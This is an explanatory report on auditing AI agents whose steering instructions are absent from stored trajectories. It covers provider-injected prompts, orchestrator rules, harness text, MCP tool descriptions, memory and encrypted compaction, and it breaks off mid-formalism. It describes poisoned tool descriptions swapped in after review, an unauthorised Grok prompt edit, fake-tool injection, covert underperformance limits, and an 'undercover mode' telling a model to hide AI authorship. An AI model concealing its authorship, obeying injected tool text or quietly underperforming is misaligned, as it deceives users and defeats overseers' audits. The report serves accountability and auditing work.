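# Auditing AI agents when the instructions that drive them are missing from their records

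## How can an agent act on an instruction that its records do not show?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads an input, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. Companies use agents to write software, search files, deal with customers and pay out money. When an agent does the wrong thing, an auditor has to work out why from the record, which is whatever logs, traces or transcripts of the run someone stored and the auditor can get. The core of a record is usually the agent's trajectory, the sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run.

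Standing instructions, commands from another program, text bundled with a tool, and settings can all steer an agent, but the software that stores the agent's trajectory may have no field for them. An out-of-band instruction is anything that directs an agent's behaviour but arrives through a channel that its stored trajectory does not cover. Someone reading the trajectory then sees an action without its cause, and may mistakenly conclude that the agent acted on its own initiative.

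### Forty refunds on a Monday

A shop might run an orchestrator, a refund agent and a payment tool. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and decides what each one sees. The refund agent talks to customers and decides their claims, and the payment tool sends the money. This is an ordinary arrangement. The sample code in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* has a triage agent that can pass a customer to a refund agent, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists a refund agent as an example of an agent that another agent can use as a tool.

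The shop's written policy requires proof of purchase, but on Monday the refund agent approves 40 refunds, each under $200, without it. The orchestrator has added a line to the agent's system prompt telling it to skip proof of purchase for orders under $200 this week. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the company running or supplying the model places before the conversation. The agent's trajectory contains the customers' messages, its own replies and its tool calls, but not the line the orchestrator added.

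A system like this one involves three parties. The provider is the company that serves the model, the operator (here the shop) is the company that builds a product on it, and the user (here the customer) is the person who uses the product. Any of them can add text to the model's input, and so can the tools.

### How the loop runs

Each call to the model starts from "the same blank slate", as Willison writes in *How coding agents work*, with no memory of earlier calls. The surrounding software, called the harness, therefore has to replay the conversation each time. The harness assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its history. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each request contains the system prompt, the project context, every earlier message and tool result, and then the new message, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

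Suppose a customer tells a shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The refund agent's harness builds an input from the system prompt, the definitions of the tools the agent may use, any earlier messages and the complaint. The model then generates either a reply to the customer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, such as a $60 refund on a given order. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness extracts the request from the text, calls the payment tool, appends the result to the input and queries the model again. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. The harness also saves some of this material. Its designers decide how much to save, often to let conversations resume and to keep costs down, without considering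 what an auditor would need.

The user may write very little of an agent's input. Bolin explains that before Codex adds the user's message, it inserts a description of the agent's permissions on the computer, optional instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several sources, and a note of the current folder. The request also includes general instructions and a list of tools. The provider's server then arranges all this into the final prompt and adds a system message whose content it controls.

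Each tool also comes with a name and a description. LangChain's *Context engineering in agents*, a guide to a framework for building agents, says that these guide the model's reasoning about when to use the tool. Tool-side context is text or settings of this kind, supplied by a tool or the server behind it. A tool server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

### The model's input and the stored trajectory

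The model's input and the stored trajectory are different objects, though they share a lot of text. *Roller* (Valen Team, 2026), a paper on software for collecting agent trajectories, distinguishes between the requests that a harness sends to a model, the session log that the harness keeps, and the training examples that someone may later build from that log.

A little notation shows when the log would be enough. Write $x_k$ for the input to the model's $k$-th call, $y_k$ for the response, $o_k$ for what the tools returned and $u_k$ for any new message from the user. A history is append-only when each input is the previous one plus whatever has happened since:

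$$x_{k+1} = x_k \oplus y_k \oplus o_k \oplus u_k$$

Here $\oplus$ concatenates text. If the history is append-only, anyone who has $x_1$ and the later messages can rebuild every input exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) similarly defines a trajectory as all the messages in order, including the initial system prompt, and limits this definition to append-only agents.

The refund agent fails the test at the first input, $x_1$. The orchestrator's line is in $x_1$ and therefore in every later input, so the model received it at each decision. The harness kept the responses, the tool results and the customers' messages, but it did not keep all of $x_1$, and the line appears in none of the entries on disk.

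Many harnesses are not append-only. Google's Agent Development Kit rebuilds what the model sees for every call. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, calls this the working context. The kit compiles it from instructions, selected past events and sometimes memory, sends it to the model and then discards it. The kit keeps the session, a log of messages, tool calls, results, control signals and errors. Lin describes the session as the "ground truth", which is fair for a developer, but an auditor who wants to know what the model read on Monday needs the discarded working context. Someone with the session, the exact code and the settings then in force could in principle compile it again, but for the refund agent those settings include whatever the orchestrator was writing into the prompt that day, which the records do not show.

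Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish four stores: the working context; the session history, a transcript of one run kept outside the prompt; persistent memory, which lasts across runs; and the environment, meaning the files, pages or accounts the agent acts on. An agent's own state, which it carries from step to step, is mainly its message history and memory. The harness moves material between these stores, and Shah and Kathrotia call it the place "where audit evidence is produced or lost".

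A model may receive more than the text that a developer's code prepares for a call. In the robot-style agents of *EnactOpt* (2026), code constructs a context and the runtime then adds observations or messages to it. Feedback that is missing from the constructed context may therefore still be in the complete input that the model received.

A record can also contain text that the model no longer had. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shortens old tool results in the model's view but keeps the full run in separate files. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model, while the operator's software keeps the unedited history. Suppose the refund agent had used a tool to look up the written policy early in a long run. The provider could have cleared the policy an hour before the fortieth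 refund, but the trajectory would still contain it, and an auditor would reasonably assume that the model had it.

### Four ways an instruction goes missing

An instruction can affect an agent without being in the model's input, or it can be in the input but never saved. It can also be missing from the agent's records because another party stores it, or because someone stored it and later lost it. More than one of these may apply to the same instruction.

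**Some controls are never text that the model reads.** According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a request to its service can set a temperature between 0 and 2, which makes the output more or less random, and can separately control how the model selects tools. Routing determines which model answers. LangChain gives sample code that switches to a different model once a conversation passes 20 messages, and other code that removes the delete tool from the list when the user is an editor rather than an administrator. This filter changes the input by removing the tool's description, but the removal leaves no text for an auditor to read.

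A setting in the harness could have led to much the same result at the shop on Monday, though calling a setting an instruction stretches the word a little. If the harness had withheld a receipt-lookup tool for orders under $200, the agent could not have checked those purchases, even though no written instruction told it not to. The harness can also act by itself. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) sorts the steps of a run by what started them: the model alone, the model after a message from the harness, or the harness on the model's behalf. If a harness rule paid small claims automatically, the log would contain refunds that no model had decided on.

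**The instruction is in the model's input, but nobody saves it.** This is why the refund agent's trajectory lacks the orchestrator's line. LangChain calls what the model sees for a single call "transient context" and what the software saves "persistent context". In one of its examples, the software checks which privacy and health-data laws apply to a user and sends the model a message with the matching rules for that call only, leaving the saved state unchanged.

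Ordinary tools for building agents encourage developers to keep instructions separate from conversation records. In the software kit that OpenAI's *Sessions* documents, a session stores the user's input and the model's output, while the developer writes the agent's instructions in the code that defines the agent. At the level of single requests, OpenAI does not carry instructions over from one response to the next, which it says makes them simple to swap. An orchestrator could give the refund agent one rule this week and another next week, and the two stored histories would have the same form. The purpose is to let developers change a prompt without rewriting old conversations, not to hide anything.

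**Another party stores the instruction.** For example, the operator's harness never handles the provider's own system message. The same can happen when one agent delegates to another. Lin notes that with Google's kit, the calling agent can pass a sub-agent only a new prompt and withhold the earlier history. The reasons for the assignment then stay in the caller's log, if they are recorded at all. When several vendors each run part of a system, each may hold only a partial trace, which *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats as a normal feature of deployment.

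In an intermediate case, the operator holds the data but cannot read it. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the provider's service returns a shorter list of items to replace it. Bolin reports that one of these items is encrypted and represents the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The harness can save an exact copy of that item, but an auditor cannot read it.

In the shop's case, the auditor can find the missing instruction only if the orchestrator kept a copy of what it sent. Even then, the auditor has to know to look in the orchestrator's records, and an auditor whose brief covers only the refund agent might never ask for them.

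Some instructions are stored and later lost. Because long histories are expensive to process, harnesses summarise them, a step known as compaction. In Google's kit, a language model summarises older events and writes the summary into the session, after which the system can prune the originals. A summary of Monday's events at the shop might well keep the fact that the agent approved 40 small refunds but drop the temporary rule behind them, because the rule looked like a routine detail. Instructions can also disappear when someone redacts personal data or confidential prompt text from a log before handing it over. Copying can lose information by accident. Nian and colleagues describe an agent's output passing into a ticketing system that discards the details of how the agent produced it.

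Instructions can also expire before the conversations they shaped. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, stored responses are kept for 30 days by default, and operators can turn storage off. Messages, tool calls and tool outputs that an operator saves as a conversation are exempt from the 30-day limit. The stored response object has a field for the instructions, but the list of conversation items does not include them. An auditor who arrives in the sixth week after a conversation could therefore find its messages intact but the instructions gone.

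### What an auditor asks

An auditor reviewing the forty refunds asks three questions, which Nian and colleagues set out for agents in general: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to answer these questions, and they argue that nobody can hold a system accountable unless it is auditable.

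The refund agent's trajectory shows much of what happened. It contains the claims, the replies, the calls to the payment tool and, if the harness kept each call's arguments, the amounts. An auditor can establish from it that forty payments went out and that the agent never asked for a receipt. But the trajectory does not show that the agent was working under a changed prompt, which is also part of what happened.

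The written policy did not allow the refunds, and the orchestrator's line does not prove that the orchestrator had authority to suspend that policy. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it. The same is true of a prompt. If a manager had approved a week's exception to clear a backlog, the refunds were allowed. If the orchestrator's model had made up the exception, they were violations, even though the refund agent did only what its prompt required.

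Attribution means identifying the component, person or company that caused a failure or violation. It depends on provenance, meaning where each part of the agent's input came from and which later actions depended on it. Nian and colleagues give an example in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which makes an outside call that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but omits that A started the task, so an auditor can see only the agent that made the call. In the shop's record, the refund agent is in B's position. An auditor should be able to trace its action back to the orchestrator, and from there perhaps to a person who typed the rule or a document that the orchestrator misread.

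The trajectory cannot show an auditor whether a refund agent dropped the receipt check on its own or because the orchestrator told it to, since both runs could leave exactly the same messages and tool calls. A record is complete for a question only if all possible runs that leave that record have the same answer, and here the answers differ. Proving the trajectory's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed or deleted what the harness recorded, would not help, because an unaltered file can still lack an instruction that the harness never recorded.

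## Where do unrecorded instructions enter deployed agents?

The receipt rule reached the refund agent through its orchestrator. It could also have come from the provider, someone at the shop who edited the prompt, the harness, a tool's server or the agent's memory. Most of these routes have been documented in real products. Outsiders often discovered these cases by accident, when a model gave an odd answer or a company mistakenly published its source code, so other cases have probably gone unnoticed.

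### Text that the provider adds

Developers who call a hosted model through an API may not realize that it can receive other text before their system prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that this happens with OpenAI's GPT-5. Willison sent only the words "current date" and got back the correct date, 2025-08-15, although nothing in the request contained it. After Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so the developer's prompt had not replaced whatever supplied the date.

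That test proves only that a date reached the model. For the rest, Willison relied on text that Tommy Hughes had extracted from GPT-5. The text described the model as an assistant working through an API, set a default "oververbosity" (how wordy its answers should be) of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave an unexplained number labelled "Juice". Willison could not confirm the wording, but when he asked the model for its oververbosity setting without mentioning a number, it answered "about 3/10".

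OpenAI had admitted to a smaller addition the year before. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* (2024), a developer was testing GPT-4o mini with very short system messages. The model kept replying to a sentence the developer had not written, about having training data up to October 2023. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company appended this sentence for GPT-4o mini. The employee said that the model got recent events wrong more often without it, and that OpenAI could not count on every developer to read the documentation and add it. The employee called the failure to document the change "definitely a miss" and wanted a page that listed all such changes. The addition did not show up in the usage figures either. In one test, the API reported 11 input tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the same number the developer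 had calculated for the request without the extra sentence.

A date added to the prompt can change what an agent does and how its record reads. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), a developer needed a scheduling test with a fixed date, and told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models did so. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February with high confidence, and noted that it had followed a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. The developer had not written that message and could not remove it. An auditor who had only the developer's prompt and the answer would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 mini had ignored its instructions.

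*You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, by the evaluation company Andon Labs, describes a simulation set in August 2026 in which GPT-5 mini's reasoning mentioned a system date in September 2025. The mismatch revealed that the setting was simulated, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *TO OPENAI* (2025) is a developer's complaint about ordinary applications. The hidden text for GPT-5 included the model's knowledge cutoff date, and the developer reported that this made the model refuse newer information even when the application had looked it up and supplied it.

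OpenAI was still adding text in 2026. A reply in the evaluation thread quotes a later version, for GPT-5.2, that bars stock compliments and unrequested emojis but lets developers override these defaults. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4, released in March, gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation gave August 2025, and another forum member reproduced the error. In May, users in *Stealth Model Swap?* got the same June 2024 answer from GPT-5.5, whose documented cutoff was December 2025. OpenAI's staff left three explanations open: an outdated self-description, routing to another model, or a mistake in the documentation or interface. A model's statement about its own cutoff is weak evidence of a hidden prompt, since models often get their cutoffs wrong without one.

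The evidence for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's current family, is firmer but narrower. When a developer turns on the feature that lets one agent create others, OpenAI gives every agent a message that the developer cannot edit or remove, according to the company's guide to the feature, which prints the text. It is less clear whether ordinary GPT-6.2 requests also get a hidden date or cutoff. In its entries from mid-January to early August, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no option to override the date.

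OpenAI's newer service for building agents layers instructions in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, a developer's custom instructions go after the agent's "default base instructions". The stored description of an agent has a field for the custom instructions but none for the base ones, so a developer can save everything sent to OpenAI and still lack part of the prompt.

### Changes to the operator's prompt

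At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. The bot then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including a question about business software. Grok's maker, xAI, was both provider and operator. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

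xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. The company promised further checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not release the words that had caused the trouble. Nor did it explain how the change had at first gone unnoticed, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. The prompts that xAI then published contained mostly technical instructions.

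Publishing an agent's prompt can expose unapproved instructions, as it did with Grok in February, three months before the May incident. Users could read Grok's prompt at the time, and several found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI removed the line after people pointed it out, and that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, people had to guess at the instruction from the bot's replies alone, which were coherent and sometimes cited statistics.

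An outsider may also hold the only public copy of a system prompt. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users, and an OpenAI employee said that the system prompt used at launch had unintended effects. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) could show what OpenAI had changed only because someone known for extracting prompts had saved the versions from before and after the fix.

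Even an honestly published prompt may not be the one that ran, because operators usually publish a template. A template is text with gaps, which software fills in when it calls the model. If $T_v$ is version $v$ of the template and $z_t$ is the set of values that the software inserts at time $t$, the model reads

$$p_t = T_v(z_t)$$

A reader who has $T_v$ still needs to know which version was live at the time and what values filled its blanks. OpenAI's published text for groups of agents is such a template. One sentence gives each agent the maximum number of agents that can be active at once. The published version has a formula in place of that number, which adds one to the developer's limit on subagents. With the default limit of 3, the model receives 4.

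Leaving that number out of the record matters little, but a gap in a template can also hold a whole paragraph. Suppose the refund agent's template ended with "Exceptions in force today:" and a gap. The shop could publish the template word for word, and the published text would still not show the rule about receipts that the orchestrator inserted on Monday. Templates can also include or drop whole passages depending on the user or the task.

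Publishing a prompt also helps auditors only if the public copy matches the prompt the system is running. An employee who can change the live prompt without review can presumably do so without updating the copy on GitHub. A better record is the filled-in prompt, saved for each call with its version number and the name of whoever approved that version. Operators are well placed to keep this record, although their logging software may omit prompt text unless someone enables that setting.

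### What the harness inserts

Harness text often mixes sensible housekeeping with rules whose reasons are hard to guess. The base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex forbid the model to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone who read a trajectory in which the agent called a pigeon a bird would not guess that this rule was the reason. Users can also add text through the harness. Claude Code puts the full contents of a project file called CLAUDE.md into the system prompt, so an auditor needs the version of the file that existed on the day of the run.

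The most disputed harness instruction became public on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code, which Fortune (2026) put at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Readers found an "undercover mode" for Anthropic's own employees. According to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), this mode adds a passage to the system prompt that tells the model it is working undercover in a public code repository and warns, "Do not blow your cover." The model's commit messages, the notes that accompany each change to the code, must not include codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal project names or Slack channels. They also must not mention that the author is an AI or include the line that normally credits Claude as co-author.

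*Claude Code's Undercover Mode* describes how the harness decides when to add the undercover text to the system prompt. The harness compares the repository's address with a built-in list of some twenty to thirty private repositories and turns the mode off only if the address matches one of them. Employees can force the mode on but not off. The comparison runs in the background when the program starts, and the mode stays on until it finishes. If the address matches, the harness discards its saved prompt and builds a new one without the undercover text. Two turns of the same session can therefore run under different system prompts without the user doing anything to cause the change. An auditor who saved only the first prompt would then have the wrong one for the rest of the session.

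One interpretation is that the mode exists to stop leaks. A codename in a public repository's history is very hard to take back, while a missing credit does little harm, which would explain why the mode is on by default and has no off switch. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that several commenters on the forum Hacker News took this view. Critics there pointed instead to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would", and argued that Anthropic was passing off an AI's work as a person's in projects that other people maintain.

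Preventing leaks explains most of the list, but not the removal of the co-author credit. The harness already substitutes a publicly known model name in the co-author line when it does not recognise a model, so it could have credited Claude in that line without revealing a codename. Whatever Anthropic intended, removing the credit concealed that an AI had written the code. In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a company spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. The spokesperson did not explain or defend the undercover instructions in that statement.

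The mode's missing instruction also removed authorship from the project's commit history, which maintainers rely on to learn who wrote what. Public builds of Claude Code do not contain the mode, so nobody outside Anthropic could have found it by taking the product apart. Anthropic's records of the assembled prompts would show the instruction, if the company keeps them, and so would the source code together with the repository's address.

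### Tasks that one agent writes for another

When the orchestrator is a model, it may give the next agent an instruction that no person has written or read. OpenAI began offering a hosted version of this arrangement in July 2026. A root agent creates subagents, gives them tasks and sends them messages, while OpenAI's servers run the exchange. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once, but a run has no fixed limit on how many subagents it creates or how many layers deep they go.

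The developer's software receives an entry for each of these actions. When the root agent creates a subagent, the entry contains the new agent's name, its creator's name and a setting for how much of the earlier conversation to pass on. OpenAI encrypts the task itself and the messages agents send each other. Had the shop used this service, its record might show that the root agent assigned the refund agent a task on Monday morning, before the first of the forty refunds, but not what the task was. The record would still be useful because it would show that an instruction existed and who sent it.

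The record contains even less information because developers cannot request summaries of the agents' reasoning while the feature is on, and because OpenAI automatically compacts each agent's history separately when it grows long. OpenAI's newer agent service has a format that allows either plain or encrypted text for messages between agents, so delegation does not require encryption.

Even when auditors can read a task message, they might not learn the reasons behind it. The leaked Claude Code source contained a "coordinator mode", in which one agent directs several workers. Its prompt forbids the coordinator to delegate lazily with phrases such as "based on your findings", and requires it to read the workers' findings and tell the next worker exactly what to do. This probably produces better code, but the worker receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it. An auditor who wants the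 reason has to go back to what the coordinator read.

### Instructions from tool servers

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server sends its tool descriptions to the harness, which passes them to the model. The 2025 editions of the specification also let a server send general instructions, which the harness may add to the system prompt.

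A tool's description can direct the model as firmly as a system prompt. If the vendor of the shop's payment tool had described it as "Sends refunds. Amounts under $200 need no proof of purchase", the refund agent might well have approved the same forty claims. Nobody at the shop would have written that sentence, and the vendor may have meant only that its own software did not require a receipt.

OpenAI's agent service would not record such a sentence if it came from an MCP server's tool description. For each call to an MCP tool, the log keeps the tool's name, the arguments, the output, any error and a label for the server, but it has no field for the description that the model read before making the call. The agent's stored configuration includes the descriptions of tools that a developer defines directly, but for an MCP server it holds only connection settings and, optionally, a list of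 permitted tools. The sample code in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* attaches a server with a label and a web address. The vendor can rewrite every tool description at that address without changing the operator's configuration.

An attacker who controls a server, or breaks into one, can also write a tool description that gives the agent orders unrelated to the tool. They can show a harmless description while the operator is reviewing the server and replace it later. Saving a copy of the tool list whenever the server sends one would preserve evidence of both attacks. The operator's harness handles that list when it connects to the server itself, but if the provider makes the connection, the operator may never see the list.

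A captured prompt can also mislead an auditor by including tools that don't exist. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* relays an analysis by Alex Kim, who found a mode in which the program can request that Anthropic's server insert fake tools into the system prompt. The fake tools are meant to corrupt the data of competitors who record Claude Code's traffic to train their own models. An auditor who found one in a captured prompt could waste time looking for a server that provides it.

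### Memory and compacted histories

An instruction can persist after the conversation it arrived in, or persist only in a form an auditor cannot read. OpenAI has offered automatic compaction since February 2026. Once a conversation passes a size limit the developer sets, the server replaces older material with an encrypted item like the one Codex receives.

According to OpenAI's guide to compaction, an encrypted compaction item can contain more than a summary. When a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction stores the tool's definition inside the item. The model can still use the tool, but the output has no separate entry for the definition. The guide also suggests keeping requests small by leaving out everything before the latest compaction item. The advice covers only what developers send, but a developer who follows it and uses the same list as an archive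 will delete the readable records and keep only the encrypted item.

Whether an instruction stays readable may depend on where it came from. Documentation that a user quotes in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* describes a manual version of the service, which keeps users' messages word for word but replaces the model's messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. An auditor could then still read a customer's request, but not a rule that the refund agent had picked up from a tool's output.

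An agent with memory that lasts across conversations may write some of its own instructions. The leaked Claude Code source included a background process, "Dream", that tidies up the agent's memory files. Once at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since its last run, it reads through logs and earlier notes, merges what seems useful and deletes facts that later evidence contradicts. Suppose the refund agent had a memory like this and noted on Monday that small claims need no receipt. The note could have guided it on Tuesday, in a session where no orchestrator mentioned the rule. A week later, the process might find the written policy and delete the note as an error. Unless the shop had kept dated copies of the memory files, an auditor would then find a correct memory and a batch of unexplained refunds.

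### Interventions that are not text

A provider can change a model's behavior in ways that a complete record of its input would not show. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, a safety document, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the card on three methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its output in some direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of the model's parameters. The last two leave the user's prompt unchanged.

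Users got no notice of this. For requests about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Fable 5 openly switched to a less powerful model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that they avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a weak answer reflected the model's ability or the hidden limits. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised, said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limits visible.

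The objection is stronger for agents because their answers feed into later steps. If a coding agent had written poor training software under these limits, an auditor with the agent's entire input would have seen a clear request, a capable model and bad code, and would probably have blamed an ordinary mistake. Only Anthropic could have known whether the safeguard had acted on that request. When a safeguard gives a visible notice, the harness can save it.

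Providers also cache model states, the results of a model's calculations on its input, to avoid processing the same opening text repeatedly. Since May 2026, OpenAI has kept these caches for 24 hours by default, except for organisations that have arranged for it to retain no data. Such a cache adds no instructions because the provider computed it from text already in the input, so an auditor who has that text loses nothing when the cache expires.

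That would change if agents sent each other such states instead of messages, which researchers have tried in experiments. The receiving agent would then act on an array of numbers that had never been put into words. A harness could save the array and feed it to the same model again to see what happened, but nobody could read it the way they can read the orchestrator's line about receipts.

The table sets out who writes each kind of instruction and where an auditor might look for it.

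| Channel | Who writes the instruction | Who can normally see it | Which record could hold it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's added text | Provider | Provider; developers only if it publishes the text | Provider's copy of the assembled prompt | Dates and cutoffs in OpenAI's API |
| Provider's changes to the model's calculations | Provider | Provider | Provider's log of safeguards; the response, if it carries a notice | Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 |
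| Operator's system prompt | Operator's staff or software | Operator; the public sees a template at best | Filled-in prompt for each call, with version and approval | Grok on X, May 2025 |
| Harness text | Harness developer; users, through project files | Harness developer; sometimes the operator | Prompt as assembled at each turn; source code and settings | Claude Code's undercover mode |
| Task from another agent | A model | The agents and whoever runs them | Orchestrator's log, if readable | Encrypted tasks in OpenAI's multi-agent service |
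| Tool descriptions and server instructions | Tool vendor, or an attacker with access to the server | Vendor and whoever connects to the server | Dated copies of the server's tool list | OpenAI's MCP call log, which has no field for descriptions |
| Memory and compacted history | The agent, or the provider's service | Operator, unless the provider encrypts it | Original messages; dated copies of memory files | OpenAI's encrypted compaction items |

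## When is a record complete enough to judge an action?

An auditor rarely needs every record of an agent's run. The payment tool's log is enough to show whether a customer got $60 back for a cracked kettle, even without the system prompt, but it doesn't show who decided to skip proof of purchase. A record is therefore complete enough for a particular question if the answer is the same for every possible run that could have produced that record.

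In symbols, let $\mathrm{rec}(X)$ be the record that a run $X$ leaves and $q(X)$ the answer to question $q$ for that run. A record $L$ is complete for $q$ if, for all possible runs $X$ and $X'$,

$$\mathrm{rec}(X) = \mathrm{rec}(X') = L \;\Rightarrow\; q(X) = q(X')$$

An auditor can show that a record is too incomplete to answer a question by describing two runs that would leave the same record but have different answers. The shop's record from Monday contains the customers' messages, the refund agent's replies, and the time, arguments and result of each tool call, but no system prompt. The refund agent could have left this record by obeying an instruction from the orchestrator to skip the receipt check or by skipping it on its own. The auditor can therefore tell that a refund was issued, but not who decided to skip the check.

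The runs that count as possible depend on what the auditor can safely assume. If the payment tool sometimes reports success for a payment that the bank later rejects, Monday's record does not even show whether the customers got their money. But if the auditor knew from the harness's code that no other program could write to the prompt, they could rule out the orchestrator's line without seeing the prompt.

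Database researchers call this problem query determinacy. Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018), in *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy*, describe someone who cannot open a database but can see the answers to certain fixed queries, called views, and wants to compute the answer to another query from them. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) gives an example in which the views report only paths of three or four links. The views are empty for a database with a single point and no links, and also for one with a single path of two links, so empty views don't reveal whether the database contains any links. Determinacy requires the views to be enough for every possible database, whereas an auditor usually has one record and needs to know only whether that one is enough.

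A run can also complete its task while violating procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. In 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes, depending on the model and setting, the agent violated procedure, for example by breaking the company's policy or misstating it to the customer. An AI judge identified the violations, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

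### The parts of a verdict

Auditing, as Nian and colleagues use the word, is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence that an auditable system keeps. Accountability is the goal of that work, and they write the result of an audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

For the kettle refund, $s$ is the $60 payment and $c$ is its context, including any retries or approvals. The verdict $\nu$ is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The chain of responsibility, $r$, runs from the refund agent back to the orchestrator and perhaps to a manager, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so the framework has five dimensions, with two metrics each.

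| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | $s$ | Action coverage rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that the record keeps for each of those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | $c$ | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
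| Policy checkability | $\nu$ | Structural policy decidability rate: share of policies that the record can decide. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | $r$ | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a fully traceable chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links that an auditor can trace |
| Evidence integrity | $\sigma$ | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from no protection to signed entries. Verification cost: time needed to check the protection |

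Monday's record scores high on some measures and low on others. All forty payments appear in it, so its action coverage rate is 1. If an auditor needs the order, amount, recipient and result to reconstruct a payment, and the harness kept all four, record fidelity is also 1. (A log with only the tool's name for each payment would still have full coverage but much lower fidelity.) If each refund went through setup, conversation and payment, and the record omits the setup, lifecycle phase coverage is two thirds. If each setup took one step, the gap burden is 40 steps. If a manager had asked for the exception, each chain of responsibility would have three links: the agent, the orchestrator and the manager. The record shows only the agent, so attribution completeness is 0 and the average depth is 1.

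The perfect fidelity score is a little misleading because record fidelity counts only the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct an action's outward effect, and the system prompt is not one of them. A harness could score perfectly on both action metrics without ever saving an instruction. The missing instruction lowers the score only if a policy depends on it, or if the missing setup or the broken chain of responsibility reveals the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers more in its guidance to developers on auditability, which lists inputs among the things to log, along with tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning.

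Under the framework, a run is auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the operator chooses. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, measure how hard an audit is, not whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough. They have tested parts of the framework separately, including in an experiment on recovering lost attribution, but have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system.

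### Five refund policies

A missing instruction most directly harms policy checkability. Nian and colleagues restrict this dimension to structural policies, rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. Checking a policy $\pi$ against a record $L$ can return comply, violate, or undecidable, written $\bot$. The result is undecidable when the record lacks the information needed to tell whether the agent complied.

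Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which this happens. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that the policy requires and $S_\pi$ the steps of the run that could supply them, of which there must be at least one. Let $\widehat{F}(s;L)$ be the fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the record. Then

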